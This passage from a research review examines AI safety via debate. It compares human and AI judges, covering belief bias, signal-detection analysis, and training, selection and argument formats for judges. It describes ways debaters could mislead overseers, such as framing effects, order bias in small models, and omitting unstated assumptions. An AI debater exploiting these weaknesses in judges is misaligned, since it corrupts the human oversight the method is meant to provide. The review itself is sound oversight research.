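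General beliefs still had a strong influence. Across the three groups, people with the right general belief went from 65% to 70% correct, and those with the wrong one went from 28% to 44%. Those with the wrong belief gained more mainly because more of them started out wrong. Among people whose specific answers were wrong, the debate corrected 38% of those with the right general belief and 33% of those with the wrong one. But people with the wrong general belief were more than twice as likely to abandon a right answer (28% against 12%). A false belief about whether a technology exists apparently did little to stop people from accepting a correction, but it made them more willing to accept a falsehood.

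Carro and colleagues also tested whether the benefit carries over to related questions. After reading a debate on one question, 89 other people answered a different question on the same topic, and 58.4% were right. Because this score is close to the main group's, the researchers think the benefit transfers. However, the score isn't reliably above chance, and the interval for the difference between the two groups runs from 15 points in one direction to 13 in the other.

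There are two further reasons for caution. People in the consultancy group questioned the AI system themselves, whereas people in the debate groups read a finished transcript, so the procedures differed in more than the number of sides. The researchers also wrote the statements themselves and didn't have experts check them. For example, they counted as true the general belief that 3D printing has made it possible to fabricate human organs, but whether it is true depends on what counts as an organ.

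### Better judgement or a different threshold

Accuracy can improve because debate helps judges tell right answers from wrong ones, or merely because it changes how readily they abandon their first answers. The published results of both experiments are detailed enough to separate the two. In the table, d′ measures how much more likely judges were to keep a right first answer than a wrong one. A negative c means they leaned towards keeping their first answer, right or wrong.

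| Experiment and procedure | Right at first, then switched | Wrong at first, then switched | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues, debate | 15% (43 of 283) | 45% (74 of 165) | 0.90 | −0.58 |
| Rahman and colleagues, consultancy | 31% (85 of 275) | 46% (79 of 173) | 0.39 | −0.30 |
| Carro and colleagues, debate (three groups) | 16% (25 of 157) | 35% (58 of 167) | 0.61 | −0.70 |
| Carro and colleagues, consultancy | 44% (18 of 41) | 41% (16 of 39) | −0.07 | −0.19 |

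Debate corrected no more wrong answers than consultancy did, but in both experiments judges switched from a right answer to a wrong one far less often after a debate. This makes sense because half of the consultants argued for a falsehood with nobody to contradict them, whereas in a debate someone always argues for the right answer.

Judges were also better at telling when to change their minds in the debates. They were about two to three times as likely to change a wrong answer as a right one, whereas in the second consultancy experiment they were about equally likely to change either.

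Whether judges held on to their first answers too firmly depends on how often those answers were right. In the COVID-19 debates, first answers were right 63% of the time. With a d′ of 0.90, the best criterion would have been about −0.60, and the judges' actual criterion was −0.58. On average, then, they gave their first answers about as much weight as the accuracy of those answers justified.

In the technology debates, first answers were right slightly less than half the time, so judges should have given them no weight. They still tended to keep them, as their criterion of −0.70 shows. Their prior beliefs moved the threshold when they shouldn't have, but this had a fairly small effect on accuracy. With the best criterion, the judges would have been right about 62% of the time instead of 59%. If their d′ had doubled and they had held on to their first answers just as firmly, they would have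 been right about 68% of the time. Better arguments, or more skill in weighing them, would therefore have helped these judges more than removing their prior beliefs.

The comparison between the two experiments is rough because these estimates come from averages over people and questions, which can make d′ look lower than it is. The COVID-19 judges had more time, could ask questions and had been selected for their engagement, any of which could explain their higher d′.

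Debaters may also learn to persuade judges by means other than good evidence. In an experiment with 369 people, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, 2026) found that changing how one side presented its case, but not the underlying evidence, moved verdicts 8.6 points towards that side (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2), whether that side was right or wrong.

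### Confidence and votes

If judges know when they are likely to be right, a developer can use their confident verdicts and discard the rest. Consultancy made this harder. In the technology experiment, it raised judges' average confidence from 57 to 73 out of 100, while their accuracy fell slightly. Debate raised confidence less, from 58 to 68, and accuracy also rose.

The COVID-19 judges' Brier scores, where lower is better, worsened from 0.266 to 0.335 after consultancy and improved from 0.272 to 0.231 after debate. Always answering "50%" would score 0.25, which is better than the judges' score after consultancy and only slightly worse than their score after debate.

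Confident verdicts were more accurate. In a combined sample from the technology experiment, 61% of all verdicts after a debate were right, compared with 75% of those given with a confidence of at least 85. But only 28% of verdicts were that confident, so a developer who relied only on them would have to discard the other 72%.

Combining judges gave the highest accuracy in the technology experiment. Carro and colleagues sorted 216 of their participants into 72 groups of three, with all three members of a group having read the same debate, and took each group's majority vote. The majority was right in 43.1% of groups before the debate and 62.5% after it. Weighting votes by the judges' confidence raised these figures to 45.8% and 65.3%.

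These gains of 19 points look about twice as large as the gain for individuals, but that is mostly a result of how voting works. If three judges are each right with probability p and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right with probability:

3p² − 2p³

Majority voting pushes accuracy away from 50% in both directions. If each judge is right 45% of the time before a debate and 58% after it, the majority will be right 43% of the time before and 62% after, almost exactly what Carro and colleagues found. Voting adds only about four points to the final accuracy. The rest of the extra gain appears because voting also lowers the starting accuracy.

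The final 65.3% is clearly above chance, with an interval of roughly 54% to 75%. But the researchers formed the groups afterwards from people who had already taken part, so nobody has tested voting in an experiment designed for it. Weighting the votes by confidence gave the right answer in only two more of the 72 groups than an ordinary majority vote did, which is no evidence that weighting helps. In groups where most members started with the wrong general belief, even the weighted vote was right only 44% of the time after the debate.

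The 127 people who discussed the debate in small groups became more confident but no more accurate. They were right 63.0% of the time before the discussion and 62.2% after it.

### Whether AI judges do better

Developers could use AI systems as judges instead of people, and would probably have to for large-scale training. AI judges don't get tired, and developers can instruct them to consider only the arguments. But they learn from human writing, so they may also learn human habits of judgement.

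Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2024), in *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks*, gave newly written syllogisms to people and to five language models, including GPT-3.5. Like the people, all five models were more accurate when an argument's validity matched the believability of its conclusion. They were especially likely to call an invalid argument valid when its conclusion was believable. People and models were generally more sensitive to logic when the conclusion was unbelievable. As with the 1983 experiments, that pattern in raw percentages could come from a shifted threshold for calling an argument valid, so it doesn't show that belief made the models reason worse.

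The effect was much smaller in an easier task. Given the false premise that puddles are bigger than seas, both people and models usually concluded that seas are smaller than puddles. This suggests that models show belief bias mainly when the logic is hard for them. The models in this study are now several generations old, so a current system may well judge short syllogisms easily and still show the bias in a long technical dispute.

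Rahman and colleagues had GPT-4o judge the COVID-19 debates, and it was right 69.8% of the time, about the same as the human judges. They then gave it personas based on the human participants, including each person's age, politics and beliefs about COVID-19. Its accuracy rose to 77.3%, or 78.5% when the debaters also knew the persona.

The researchers suggest that judges with human-like personas could supervise advanced AI systems. Oddly, though, a model that took on people's beliefs, including sceptical ones, was more accurate than both those people and the same model without a persona. The personas probably didn't reproduce the participants' biases. With a persona, the model's verdicts matched the corresponding person's 66% of the time, but two judges with their levels of accuracy would agree on about 61% of true-or-false questions even if their mistakes were unrelated. Without a persona,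 the model agreed with people slightly more often, at 68%.

Carro and colleagues tried to give models false beliefs more directly. They instructed a judge to hold either the true or the false general belief about a topic, and to revise it if the debate gave strong enough reasons. The table shows accuracy before and after the debate for these judges and for judges with no assigned belief.

| AI judge | No assigned belief | True belief assigned | False belief assigned |
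|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 85% → 90% | 86% → 99% | 17% → 6% |
| GPT-4o | 86% → 85% | 90% → 95% | 18% → 27% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% → 96% | 99% → 100% | 6% → 8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% → 91% | 97% → 100% | 4% → 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85% → 79% | 91% → 93% | 13% → 8% |

When the models were assigned no belief, they already answered most questions correctly, so there was little room for debate to improve their accuracy. Only GPT-5.2 improved reliably. Claude Sonnet 4 became less accurate after debates, though this could be chance (p = .068), and reliably less accurate after consultancy. When a judge already has the right answer, the main effect of a skilled advocate for the wrong side is the risk of misleading it.

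Every model with a false belief recovered much less than people did. After a debate, people with the wrong general belief were right 44% of the time, while the best model in the last column was right 27% of the time. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4 moved further towards the falsehood after reading debates in which a stronger model had argued against it.

The instructions asked the judges to answer from a given point of view, so a model that keeps to a false belief may just be following them. This result therefore doesn't show that models are more stubborn than people. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that the two halves of the instruction may have conflicted. A model could respond quite differently when its false belief comes from training, and testing that would require questions that the judge gets wrong without being told to.

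Carro and colleagues showed each debate in two orders and found that three smaller open models, with between 4 and 8 billion parameters, strongly favoured whichever side came first. When assigned the true belief, Gemma-3-4B was right 95% of the time if the true side came first and 29% if it came second. This bias is unrelated to belief, but a debater could exploit it just as easily. Claude Sonnet 4 showed no clear effect of order.

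Adding more AI judges helped less than adding people. Debate didn't reliably improve the accuracy of votes by panels of three or seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 with a mixture of assigned beliefs. When three copies had to discuss the question until they agreed, accuracy fell from 49% to 44%, mostly because panels that began with a correct majority switched to the wrong answer. Panels of seven judges drawn from different models improved through discussion, from 58% to 64%, but they also had varied demographic personas, so the improvement may not have come from using different models.

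Discarding unsure verdicts, which worked fairly well for people, may fail with AI judges. In the panels, judges were more confident when their answers matched their assigned belief. Judges with a false belief were therefore less confident when they were right than when they were wrong, and keeping only their most confident verdicts would have left mostly mistakes.

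## Training and instructing judges

In the technology debates, judges would have gained more from weighing the arguments better than from giving up their prior beliefs. Attempts to instruct, train or select judges should therefore aim to raise judges' d′, which measures how well they tell good arguments from bad ones. Accepting fewer bad arguments isn't enough, because judges can do that by accepting fewer arguments of every kind.

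Suppose a judge has a d′ of 1 for all arguments, with a criterion of −0.5 when she believes the conclusion and 0.5 when she doesn't. Someone warns her that people are easily fooled, and she raises both criteria by 1.5.

| | Before the warning | After the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Valid, believable arguments she accepts | 84% | 31% |
| Valid, unbelievable arguments she accepts | 50% | 7% |
| Invalid, believable arguments she accepts | 50% | 7% |
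| Invalid, unbelievable arguments she accepts | 16% | 1% |
| Belief effect | 34 points | 15 points |
| Accuracy | 67% | 58% |

She now accepts hardly any invalid arguments with believable conclusions, and the belief effect has more than halved. But her d′ and the distance between her two criteria haven't changed, and she is right less often because she also rejects most of the valid arguments. Rotello, Heit and Dubé (2015) point out that the same problem can arise in research on memory, perception or lie detection. Two groups may differ only in how readily they give one of the answers, for instance because the experimenter rewards them differently.

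Bringing her two original criteria together would improve her accuracy by only about two percentage points. If she instead raised her d′ to 1.5 and kept the original criteria, she would be right 75% of the time.

### Telling people to set belief aside

Better instructions are easy to give, so researchers tried them early. After stressing logical necessity had failed, Evans, Newstead and Allen (1994) tried more elaborate instructions in *Debiasing by instruction*. These didn't specifically mention logical necessity, and they reduced the effect of belief. The researchers concluded that instructions can weaken the bias but not remove it.

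Heit and Rotello repeated this work in 2014 and analysed the results with a signal detection model. According to Crane's doctoral thesis, *Debiasing Reasoning* (2015), they found that the instructions moved people's threshold but did not make them better at telling valid arguments from invalid ones. Crane then gave the same instructions to 96 people, half of them students in a laboratory and half recruited online. The fuller instructions changed neither the threshold nor accuracy, but made people less confident. Each person judged only 16 syllogisms, so the experiment could have missed a modest improvement.

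Warning people about a particular bias and asking them to resist it hasn't worked well either. Crane cites one partial exception. Macpherson and Stanovich (2007) combined a warning with advice to consider the opposite and found some improvement.

Caravona, Macchi and colleagues write in *How to Get Rid of the Belief Bias* that earlier remedies often failed and that the successful ones didn't replicate. They subtly reworded the syllogism task and report a strong improvement in accuracy. If some people had thought they were being asked whether the conclusion is true, a clearer question would help them without improving their logic. This matters when designing a form for judges, though it may matter less in AI debate, where judges do have to decide which answer is true.

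### Considering the opposite

Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984) reused the two invented studies of the death penalty. They asked some students to be as unbiased as possible, and others to consider at each step whether they would have judged a study the same way if its results had favoured the other side. Crane notes that considering the opposite worked better than simply being told to avoid bias.

This makes sense if people who mark down an opposing study already think they are being fair. An instruction to be unbiased then gives them nothing to do differently, whereas the question about opposite results makes them compare the standards they apply to each side, which should bring those standards closer together. The question may not help them notice a flaw they would overlook on both sides. The experiment couldn't test this, because there was no right answer about how good each study was.

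Imagining that another answer is true has also reduced overconfidence and hindsight bias, the tendency to think after an event that it was predictable. But Crane reports that with syllogisms, advising people to test several hypotheses had little effect on belief bias. This may be because the advice doesn't teach people how to follow it. A reader who tries to imagine how a conclusion could be false still has to think of a situation in which the premises are true.

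In AI debate, the second debater already argues the opposite case, so it is more useful for a judge to ask whether she would accept the same kind of evidence from the other side than to imagine that case herself. When Recchia and colleagues gave participants arguments for both answers, the participants deferred less to the model, but it wasn't clear that they had become more discerning.

### Paying people and slowing them down

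Paying people for accuracy helps if they make mistakes because they aren't trying. According to Crane's summary, Hal Arkes argues that payment does little for errors like belief bias, in which a wrong answer comes to mind easily and people then find reasons for it. People remain confident in wrong answers even when paid, and in some experiments on other reasoning problems, payment made them less accurate. Recchia and colleagues' bonus had no detectable effect.

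Payment can also move a judge's threshold. Suppose half of an AI system's answers are right, and a developer pays a judge with a d′ of 1 twice as much for catching a wrong answer as for accepting a right one. She will earn most with a criterion of 0.69, which makes her accuracy 65% instead of the 69% she would reach with a neutral criterion. The developer may want her to be this strict, but being stricter doesn't make her better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

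Another easy way to try to slow people down is to print problems in a typeface that is hard to read. In 2013, Thompson and colleagues found that this helped people of higher ability on the Cognitive Reflection Test. But *Fluency and belief bias in deductive reasoning* (2014) reports that it lowered accuracy on syllogisms. Crane also describes a set of 16 attempts to repeat the original finding, in which the typeface made people slower but no more accurate.

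### Explaining the mistake

Short explanations have had much larger effects, though mostly on puzzles. *From bias to sound intuiting* (Boissin, Caparos and colleagues, 2021) used a problem about a bat and a ball that cost $1.10 together, where the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the total would be $1.20. The correct answer is 5 cents, which makes the bat $1.05.

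In a preliminary test with 104 people who didn't already know the answer, 21% solved the bat-and-ball problem. They then read a few sentences that gave the right answer and explained why 10 cents is wrong, and 68% solved a similar problem about a banana and an apple. After a second explanation, they had at most 6.5 seconds to answer a third problem. Of the people who answered in time, 54% were right, compared with 25% of the same people on the first problem. The third problem offered four possible answers, so some people may have guessed.

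The main experiments added a control group that received no explanation. People first answered quickly while doing a memory task, then answered again with no time limit. After the training, most people's first answers were correct, and the improvement lasted at least two months.

*Debiasing System 1* reports the same pattern, including the two-month delay, for problems that involve stereotypes. In one type, a group contains 996 businessmen and 4 firemen, and people decide whether a brave person picked at random is more likely to be a businessman or a fireman. A businessman is far more likely because the group has so many more of them, but most people first think of a fireman. In *Adieu Bias*, Franiatte, Boissin and colleagues tested this kind of training with 147 native French speakers, using both the bat-and-ball problem and stereotype problems.

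Few other remedies have done as much with as little effort as the explanations Boissin and colleagues gave. But the problems people solved afterwards closely resembled the ones they had seen explained. People could get these right with a simple rule, such as halving their first answer to a bat-and-ball problem or choosing the larger group in a problem about firemen. The explanations avoided teaching the halving trick, but people could have worked it out themselves. Neither rule would help a judge with an argument about vaccines, where nobody can tell her in advance what the tempting mistake will be. People also have no stake in what a ball costs, so success on that problem doesn't show that training reduces motivated evaluation.

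Part of the explanation's success may come from naming the tempting answer. Crane describes experiments by Moutier and Houdé in which people read about a politically active woman called Linda. People tend to think she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. This can't be right, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Teaching people the logic did little, even when the experimenter had checked that they understood it. They made fewer errors when the experimenter also explained why their first answer was misleading and had them repeat the explanation. A course for judges should probably include bad arguments that they find convincing.

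### Practice in logic

Prowse Turner and Thompson (2009) used diagrams and spoken explanations to teach small numbers of syllogisms to groups of people, who could ask questions at any point. Afterwards, the participants were better at saying whether a conclusion was necessary, possible or impossible. But Crane points out that the experiment didn't vary whether people believed the conclusions.

Crane tried a similar lesson online with believable and unbelievable conclusions, and analysed the answers of 190 people. Half first worked through four syllogisms with diagrams explaining each answer, and then everyone judged 32 more. The trained people took longer over each syllogism but were no better at telling valid arguments from invalid ones. In two of three comparisons they had become stricter, much like the suspicious judge in the table.

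People may not have understood the task. In 31% of their responses they contradicted themselves, for example by calling an argument valid and its conclusion merely possible. The instructions may have contributed. They were to choose "impossible" if a conclusion didn't follow logically, but a conclusion that is possible and not necessary doesn't follow logically either. Crane's participants also had no teacher to ask.

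In another experiment, Crane tested practice with feedback. Over two weeks, 48 undergraduates attended five sessions and judged 16 syllogisms in each. In the middle three sessions, half the students saw the word "correct" or "incorrect" after each answer. Crane scored each student's accuracy in each session and found that feedback had no effect on it, though students who received feedback became somewhat stricter about believable conclusions. Crane concluded that feedback affects the threshold for accepting a conclusion but not reasoning.

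That conclusion may be too pessimistic. Crane also fitted a logistic model to the students' "valid" and "invalid" answers, and the effect of validity changed differently over time in the two groups (p = .02). The students with feedback accepted fewer and fewer invalid arguments, with no reliable fall in how many valid ones they accepted. In the last session, when nobody received feedback, validity still affected their answers more than the other group's (p < .001).

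Crane treats this as the sort of misleading result that raw endorsement rates produce. But a logistic model uses a scale much like that of d′ instead of comparing percentages directly, so it avoids most of the problem with the interaction index. The accuracy scores are very noisy because they came from only eight believable and eight unbelievable arguments per student per session. However, the logistic model didn't allow for differences in how well students told valid arguments from invalid ones, which can make a result look more certain than it is. Feedback may have helped, and a larger experiment could settle whether it did.

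Two other results suggest that people can learn to tell valid arguments from invalid ones. In *Logical intuitions or matching heuristics*, Ghasemi and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Stephens and others, who combined a lesson in conditional ("if ... then") arguments with practice and immediate feedback. People then accepted more valid arguments and fewer invalid ones. If they had only become stricter or more lenient, both rates would have moved in the same direction. Ghasemi and colleagues' own lesson also worked better when students repeated it until they scored 90%, whereas Crane's online participants saw their four examples once.

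### Training against bias in general

Some trainers use a computer game or a video to teach people about several biases at once. Morewedge and colleagues published the best-known experiments on this kind of training in 2015. Ghasemi and colleagues cite those experiments as evidence that the benefits can last for months, and a study by Sellier and colleagues (2019) as evidence that training can carry over to decisions outside the laboratory.

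PsyPost's *Rewiring decision making* describes a test of bias training. Students played the leader of a motor-racing team deciding whether to enter a race or withdraw, in a case modelled on the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger. The case seems to favour racing at first, but students who put together two charts from the data could see that withdrawing was better. Some students happened to have the training before they worked on the case and others afterwards, and they didn't know that anyone would examine their decisions for bias.

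The racing case is a much more realistic test than another bat-and-ball problem, and hiding its purpose made it harder for students to give the answers they thought the researchers wanted. But withdrawing was always the right decision, so students whom the training had only made more cautious would also have withdrawn more often, just as a judge who rejects everything will catch every bad argument. A second version of the case, in which the charts favoured racing, would show whether trained students read the evidence better. The case also tests whether people look for evidence against their first idea, which is a different skill from judging someone else's argument.

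### From syllogisms to contested arguments

People who judge AI systems will rarely see a syllogism, so training in logic helps them only if it carries over to ordinary arguments. Researchers don't seem to have tested this directly by training people on syllogisms and then measuring their d′ on arguments about a contested subject.

The closest evidence comes from *Effects of training and instruction on analytic and belief-based reasoning processes*, which reports two studies of everyday arguments. Participants were trained on the law of large numbers, the principle that large samples are more reliable than small ones, and then judged arguments whose conclusions agreed with their beliefs, conflicted with them or did neither. The training eliminated belief bias when participants had to justify in writing how strong an argument was, but they were still biased when they rated the arguments on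 a scale.

A trained reader might write that two late buses prove nothing about a bus company, whether or not she likes the company, and still rate the argument higher if she agrees with its conclusion. People can evidently learn a principle and state it without basing their verdicts on it. This matters for AI training because developers mostly use the rating or the choice. Asking judges to write down their reasons may be worthwhile, but judges can give sensible reasons and still reach a verdict that doesn't follow from them.

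Other findings give reason to doubt that training will carry over. Crane cites research from the 1980s in which people benefited only if they learned both the abstract principle and how to apply it to the specific task. Thompson and Evans found that people's belief bias with formal arguments didn't predict their bias with informal ones. The logic lesson in Ghasemi and colleagues' experiments improved students' judgements of validity but didn't change how they judged believability.

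Even if skill in logic carried over perfectly, it would only help a judge see when a debater's evidence doesn't support its answer. She would still need another way to tell whether the evidence is true, and in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments false claims seemed to persuade people about as well as true ones.

### Choosing judges

Developers could also look for people who already judge well. Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, suggested studying debates between people before AI systems were able to debate well. Their questions included whether researchers can identify good judges, whether good judges stay good when the subject changes, and whether training improves them. If selection works, it doesn't matter much that the average person is a poor judge, because developers need only find enough good ones.

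Tests of general ability predict how well people reason about syllogisms. *Fluency and belief bias in deductive reasoning* found that people with higher cognitive ability were more accurate and shifted their threshold less when they believed a conclusion. In Crane's experiments, people who scored higher on a test of verbal and numerical ability were also more accurate. They shifted their threshold less in two of the three comparisons in the online training experiment, but not in the experiment on instructions. With Wolfe and Kurby's everyday arguments, scores on law-school test questions predicted people's d′ but not how far their beliefs moved their threshold.

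The correlations with d′ were only about .25, which limits how much a developer can gain by selecting judges with a written test. Suppose that judges' d′ averages 0.6, about what it was in the technology debates, with a standard deviation of 0.4. If test scores correlate with d′ at .25, the top tenth of scorers will average a d′ of about 0.78. With the best threshold, they will be 65% accurate, compared with 62% for an average judge.

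Another problem with popular tests is that people remember the answers. In Crane's experiment on instructions, online participants solved an average of 2.35 of the three problems on the Cognitive Reflection Test, while students solved 1.33, although the two groups did about equally well on the general ability test. Crane suspects that the online group had seen the problems before. Scores on the reflection test didn't predict accuracy with the syllogisms, and in Danry and colleagues' experiment they didn't predict resistance to deceptive explanations either.

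It is less clear whether knowing the subject makes someone a better judge. An expert can check a debater's factual claims, which training in logic would not let her do, but she probably also has firmer opinions. Taber and Lodge's best-informed students were among the most biased, and Danry and colleagues' participants were slightly easier to deceive about false headlines on topics they thought they knew well. Neither study tested experts judging arguments in their own field.

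Rahman and colleagues came closest to trying judge selection in AI debate, when they kept only their more thoughtful judges for the debates. The people they left out didn't judge any debates, so we can't tell whether selecting judges made a difference.

A more direct approach is to give candidates trial debates with known answers and keep those who judge them best. This takes many debates, because a judge whose long-run accuracy is 60% has about a one-in-four chance of scoring at least 70% on 20 debates. With 200 debates, that chance falls below one in a hundred. The believable answer also has to be wrong in about half of the trial debates, or candidates could do well by trusting what they already believed.

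## Argument formats and group discussion

Besides training or selecting better judges, a developer can change how an argument is presented or let judges discuss it with other people before they decide. The evidence for these methods is thin, and for most formats it comes from one or two experiments.

### One argument in three formats

Suppose an article claims that coffee protects the heart because coffee drinkers have fewer heart attacks than other people. A reader who already thinks coffee is healthy may accept this at once. But the argument relies on an unstated assumption that coffee causes the difference. If some people gave up coffee because they already had heart trouble, the remaining drinkers would be healthier even if coffee had no effect.

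As prose, the argument takes one sentence: "Coffee drinkers have fewer heart attacks than other people, so coffee protects the heart." An argument map sets out the same content like this:

```
Coffee protects the heart.
   because
      Coffee drinkers have fewer heart attacks than other people.
      [unstated] Coffee is what makes the difference.
```

An AI system could also turn the argument into a question: "Coffee drinkers have fewer heart attacks than other people. Does that mean coffee is the reason?"

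In the prose version, a reader can easily miss the gap at the word "so". The map puts the missing link on its own line, where she can ask whether it is true. However, someone has to notice the link before drawing it, and an AI debater trained to win has a reason to leave it out. The question directs her to the same gap and lets her decide whether the link is true. It also suggests that the answer is no, so she may become more suspicious without thinking any harder.

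### Diagrams and argument maps

Syllogisms are usually drawn as Euler diagrams, which represent each group as a circle. In the roses argument, the circle for flowers goes inside the circle for things with petals. The circle for roses also goes inside the petals circle, but the premises don't determine where. A reader can draw it outside the flowers circle, so the argument is invalid. If the second premise were instead that all roses are flowers, the roses circle would have to go inside the flowers circle, and therefore inside the petals circle, so it would follow that roses have petals.

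A diagram shows an argument's structure, but the reader still has to choose which diagram to draw. Someone who knows that roses are flowers will probably draw one circle inside the other, see that the premises and the conclusion are all true in that diagram, and stop without trying another. Selective processing theory describes the same mistake. Ghasemi and colleagues used diagrams in a logic lesson, as did Crane, but only the first lesson improved people's judgements of validity. Both lessons also explained the answers, so they don't show how much the diagrams contributed.

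Argument maps suit longer texts. *Improving analytical reasoning and argument understanding* (Cullen, Fan and colleagues, 2018) describes a version taught to students. Each claim has its own box, and a green bracket marked "because" groups the claims that support another claim. Two claims share a bracket if they support the conclusion only when combined, and have separate brackets if each supports it alone. A red bracket marked "however" introduces an objection, and a dashed border marks an unstated assumption.

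The researchers taught this method to 105 first-year students at Princeton in a 12-week seminar, which ran seven times between 2013 and 2017. The students worked in groups of two or three to map arguments from philosophy papers, such as Judith Jarvis Thomson's defence of abortion. The course called for at least ten hours of practice a week, and instructors commented in detail on each student's maps.

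Students answered logical reasoning questions from the Law School Admission Test before and after the seminar. The seminar students got an average of 2.6 more questions right the second time, while 56 other first-year students got 0.5 more. The difference was 0.71 standard deviations of the improvement in scores (95% interval 0.37 to 1.04), or about half a standard deviation of the scores themselves. A grader who didn't know who had taken the seminar also gave its students' essays higher marks (0.87 standard deviations, interval 0.26 to 1.48), though that comparison included only 15 seminar students.

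Because Princeton had its own enrolment procedure, the researchers couldn't assign students at random. For the comparison group, they recruited mainly students who had wanted a place in the seminar and missed out, which makes a difference in motivation less likely. But this group started with slightly higher scores, and people who score low on a first test tend to gain more on a second. When the researchers allowed for this, the seminar's advantage fell from about 2.1 questions to 1.5 (interval 0.67 to 2.34). They also mention that other recent studies of argument mapping found only slight improvements on the same kind of test.

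The comparison students had no training in analysing arguments. A seminar that taught the same skill in prose, with as much practice and feedback, might have worked just as well, and Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that they can't say how much of the gain came from the maps.

The admission test doesn't measure how much belief shifts a person's threshold for accepting an argument. Wolfe and Kurby's results with questions from the same test suggest that the seminar may make people better at telling good arguments from bad ones without making them much less lenient towards conclusions they believe.

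### Reading a map that somebody else drew

Judges of AI systems would mostly read argument maps, which takes much less effort than spending a semester drawing them. In the pilot experiment described in *Short Report on Initial Polarization/Argument Visualization Study*, Cullen and Sharma showed people online an argument for building a wall along the southern US border, either as prose or as a map with the same content. Opponents of the wall rated the prose argument as less intelligent than supporters did, but prior attitudes did not predict ratings of the map. Opponents rated the map 0.63 standard deviations higher than the prose (interval 0.20 to 1.1).

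To test whether people were responding only to a map's clever look, the researchers rearranged the boxes so that they no longer formed an argument. Opponents of the wall rated this jumbled map 3.6 on average and supporters rated it 4.8, a gap much like the one for prose. The proper map's effect therefore seems to depend on its structure.

Although the jumbled map contained no argument, its ratings didn't differ detectably from those of the prose. People who read the prose may have rated the claims one by one, paying little attention to how they fitted together. That would support the researchers' idea that readers lose track of an argument in prose and rely on what they already think.

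The pilot can't show that maps help people distinguish good arguments from bad ones, because everyone judged the same argument, apart from the jumbled version. The map may only have made opponents of the wall more lenient, in which case they would have liked a bad argument better too. Opponents who saw the map also became slightly more supportive of the wall, which is an improvement only if the argument was good. The researchers compared many outcomes and subgroups, and planned to repeat the experiment with other arguments.

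*Causal Perception in Question-Answering Systems* (Law, Lo and colleagues, 2021) found that showing people a scatterplot made unreasonable causal claims seem more plausible. A scatterplot of coffee drinking and heart attacks, for example, would display the stated premise but leave out the missing step from correlation to causation. A warning that correlation isn't causation had a drawback, as it seemed to make people more cautious about reasonable causal claims.

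### Questions in place of explanations

If an AI system explains what is wrong with an argument, readers can accept the explanation without checking the argument themselves. In *Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2023) had the system ask a question instead. Their 204 participants judged whether statements on divisive subjects were logically valid, and received either a question, an explanation or no feedback from the system.

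Business Digest's *Don't believe everything AI tells you* gives the example of a statement that violent video games cause aggression, based on one player stabbing another after losing at Counter-Strike. The question posed with it was whether one aggressive player means that the same is true of anyone who plays such games. Like the coffee argument, the statement has a believable conclusion that doesn't follow from the reason given.

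According to MIT Media Lab's *AI Systems that Use Questioning to Improve Critical Thinking*, people recognised flawed statements better when an AI system asked them questions than when it gave them explanations or no feedback. This is surprising because the questions gave away less than the explanations, and the system was always right, so anyone who believed its explanations would have made no mistakes. The questions also increased people's desire for more information before making up their minds.

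But suspicion could produce both effects, since a stricter judge rejects more good arguments as well as more flawed ones. The reported improvement is for flawed statements, so it shows better discernment only if people still accepted valid ones as often as before.

The questions also came from a system with accurate information about where the flaws were. A system with the wrong answer could ask about a sound step to draw attention away from a flawed one. AI debate offers some protection, since the opposing debater benefits from asking about the flawed step. The judge still has to check whether a pointed question identifies a real gap, because a debater can ask one about a good argument too.

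### Text that is hard to read

In 2007, Alter and colleagues reported that a hard-to-read typeface made people more accurate on reasoning problems. *Fluency and belief bias in deductive reasoning* reported the opposite result. In that study, 76 students each judged 64 syllogisms. Half the students read them in a large, bold black typeface, and the others in a small, light grey italic script.

Students were worse at telling valid arguments from invalid ones when the typeface was hard to read. Their d_a, a version of d′ that allows for unequal spreads, was 0.51 with the hard typeface and 0.92 with the clear one. These scores correspond to picking the valid argument from a pair about 64% and 74% of the time. Belief shifted the threshold for calling an argument valid in both groups, and the typeface did not reliably change the size of that shift.

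| More able students | d_a, believable conclusions | d_a, unbelievable conclusions |
|---|---|---|
| Clear typeface | 1.00 | 1.48 |
| Hard typeface | 0.74 | 0.76 |

When the typeface was clear, the more able students reasoned more accurately about conclusions they didn't believe than about those they did. This difference disappeared when the typeface was hard to read, but only because the students became less accurate on the unbelievable conclusions. An experimenter who looked only at the difference might have concluded that the hard typeface corrected belief bias. The researchers suggest that reading it used up mental resources that able people would otherwise have applied to the logic.

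Making arguments easier to compare seems more promising. In Trippas's forced-choice experiments, belief had no detectable effect when people saw two syllogisms side by side.

### Judging other people's arguments

Discussion may help because people notice flaws in each other's arguments that they miss in their own. In their argumentative theory of reasoning, Mercier and Sperber propose that people reason mainly to persuade others and to judge what others tell them. If so, people can be careless with their own reasons, because listeners will object to the weak ones, but they should be more careful with other people's reasons, which might mislead them.

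Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2015), in *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, asked participants to answer reasoning problems and give arguments for their answers. Participants then judged what they took to be other people's arguments about the same problems, but one of these was their own. Many of those who didn't notice rejected it. They did so more often when it defended a wrong answer than when it defended a right one, so they had become better at telling good arguments from bad as well as stricter.

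About half of the participants noticed the trick, and the analysis excluded them. Discover's *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* points out that they tended to have done well on the logic problems. Those who remained may have paid little attention to the problems or to their own answers. The experiment shows that some people will reject their own argument when they think it came from a stranger, but it may exaggerate how common this is.

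The source of an argument may affect people's judgment of it less than one might expect. Mercier and Sperber (2019) predicted that people try harder to understand a speaker they respect, but that equal effort leads to the same verdict whoever is speaking. In an experiment they describe, people evaluated equally strong arguments from highly trusted and highly distrusted sources in much the same way. In contrast, the students studied by Hahn and colleagues rated arguments higher when the source was reliable. The results probably differ because of how much people could check for themselves. Readers can check a mathematical proof without trusting whoever wrote it, but they have to rely on the person who reports the results of fifty drug trials.

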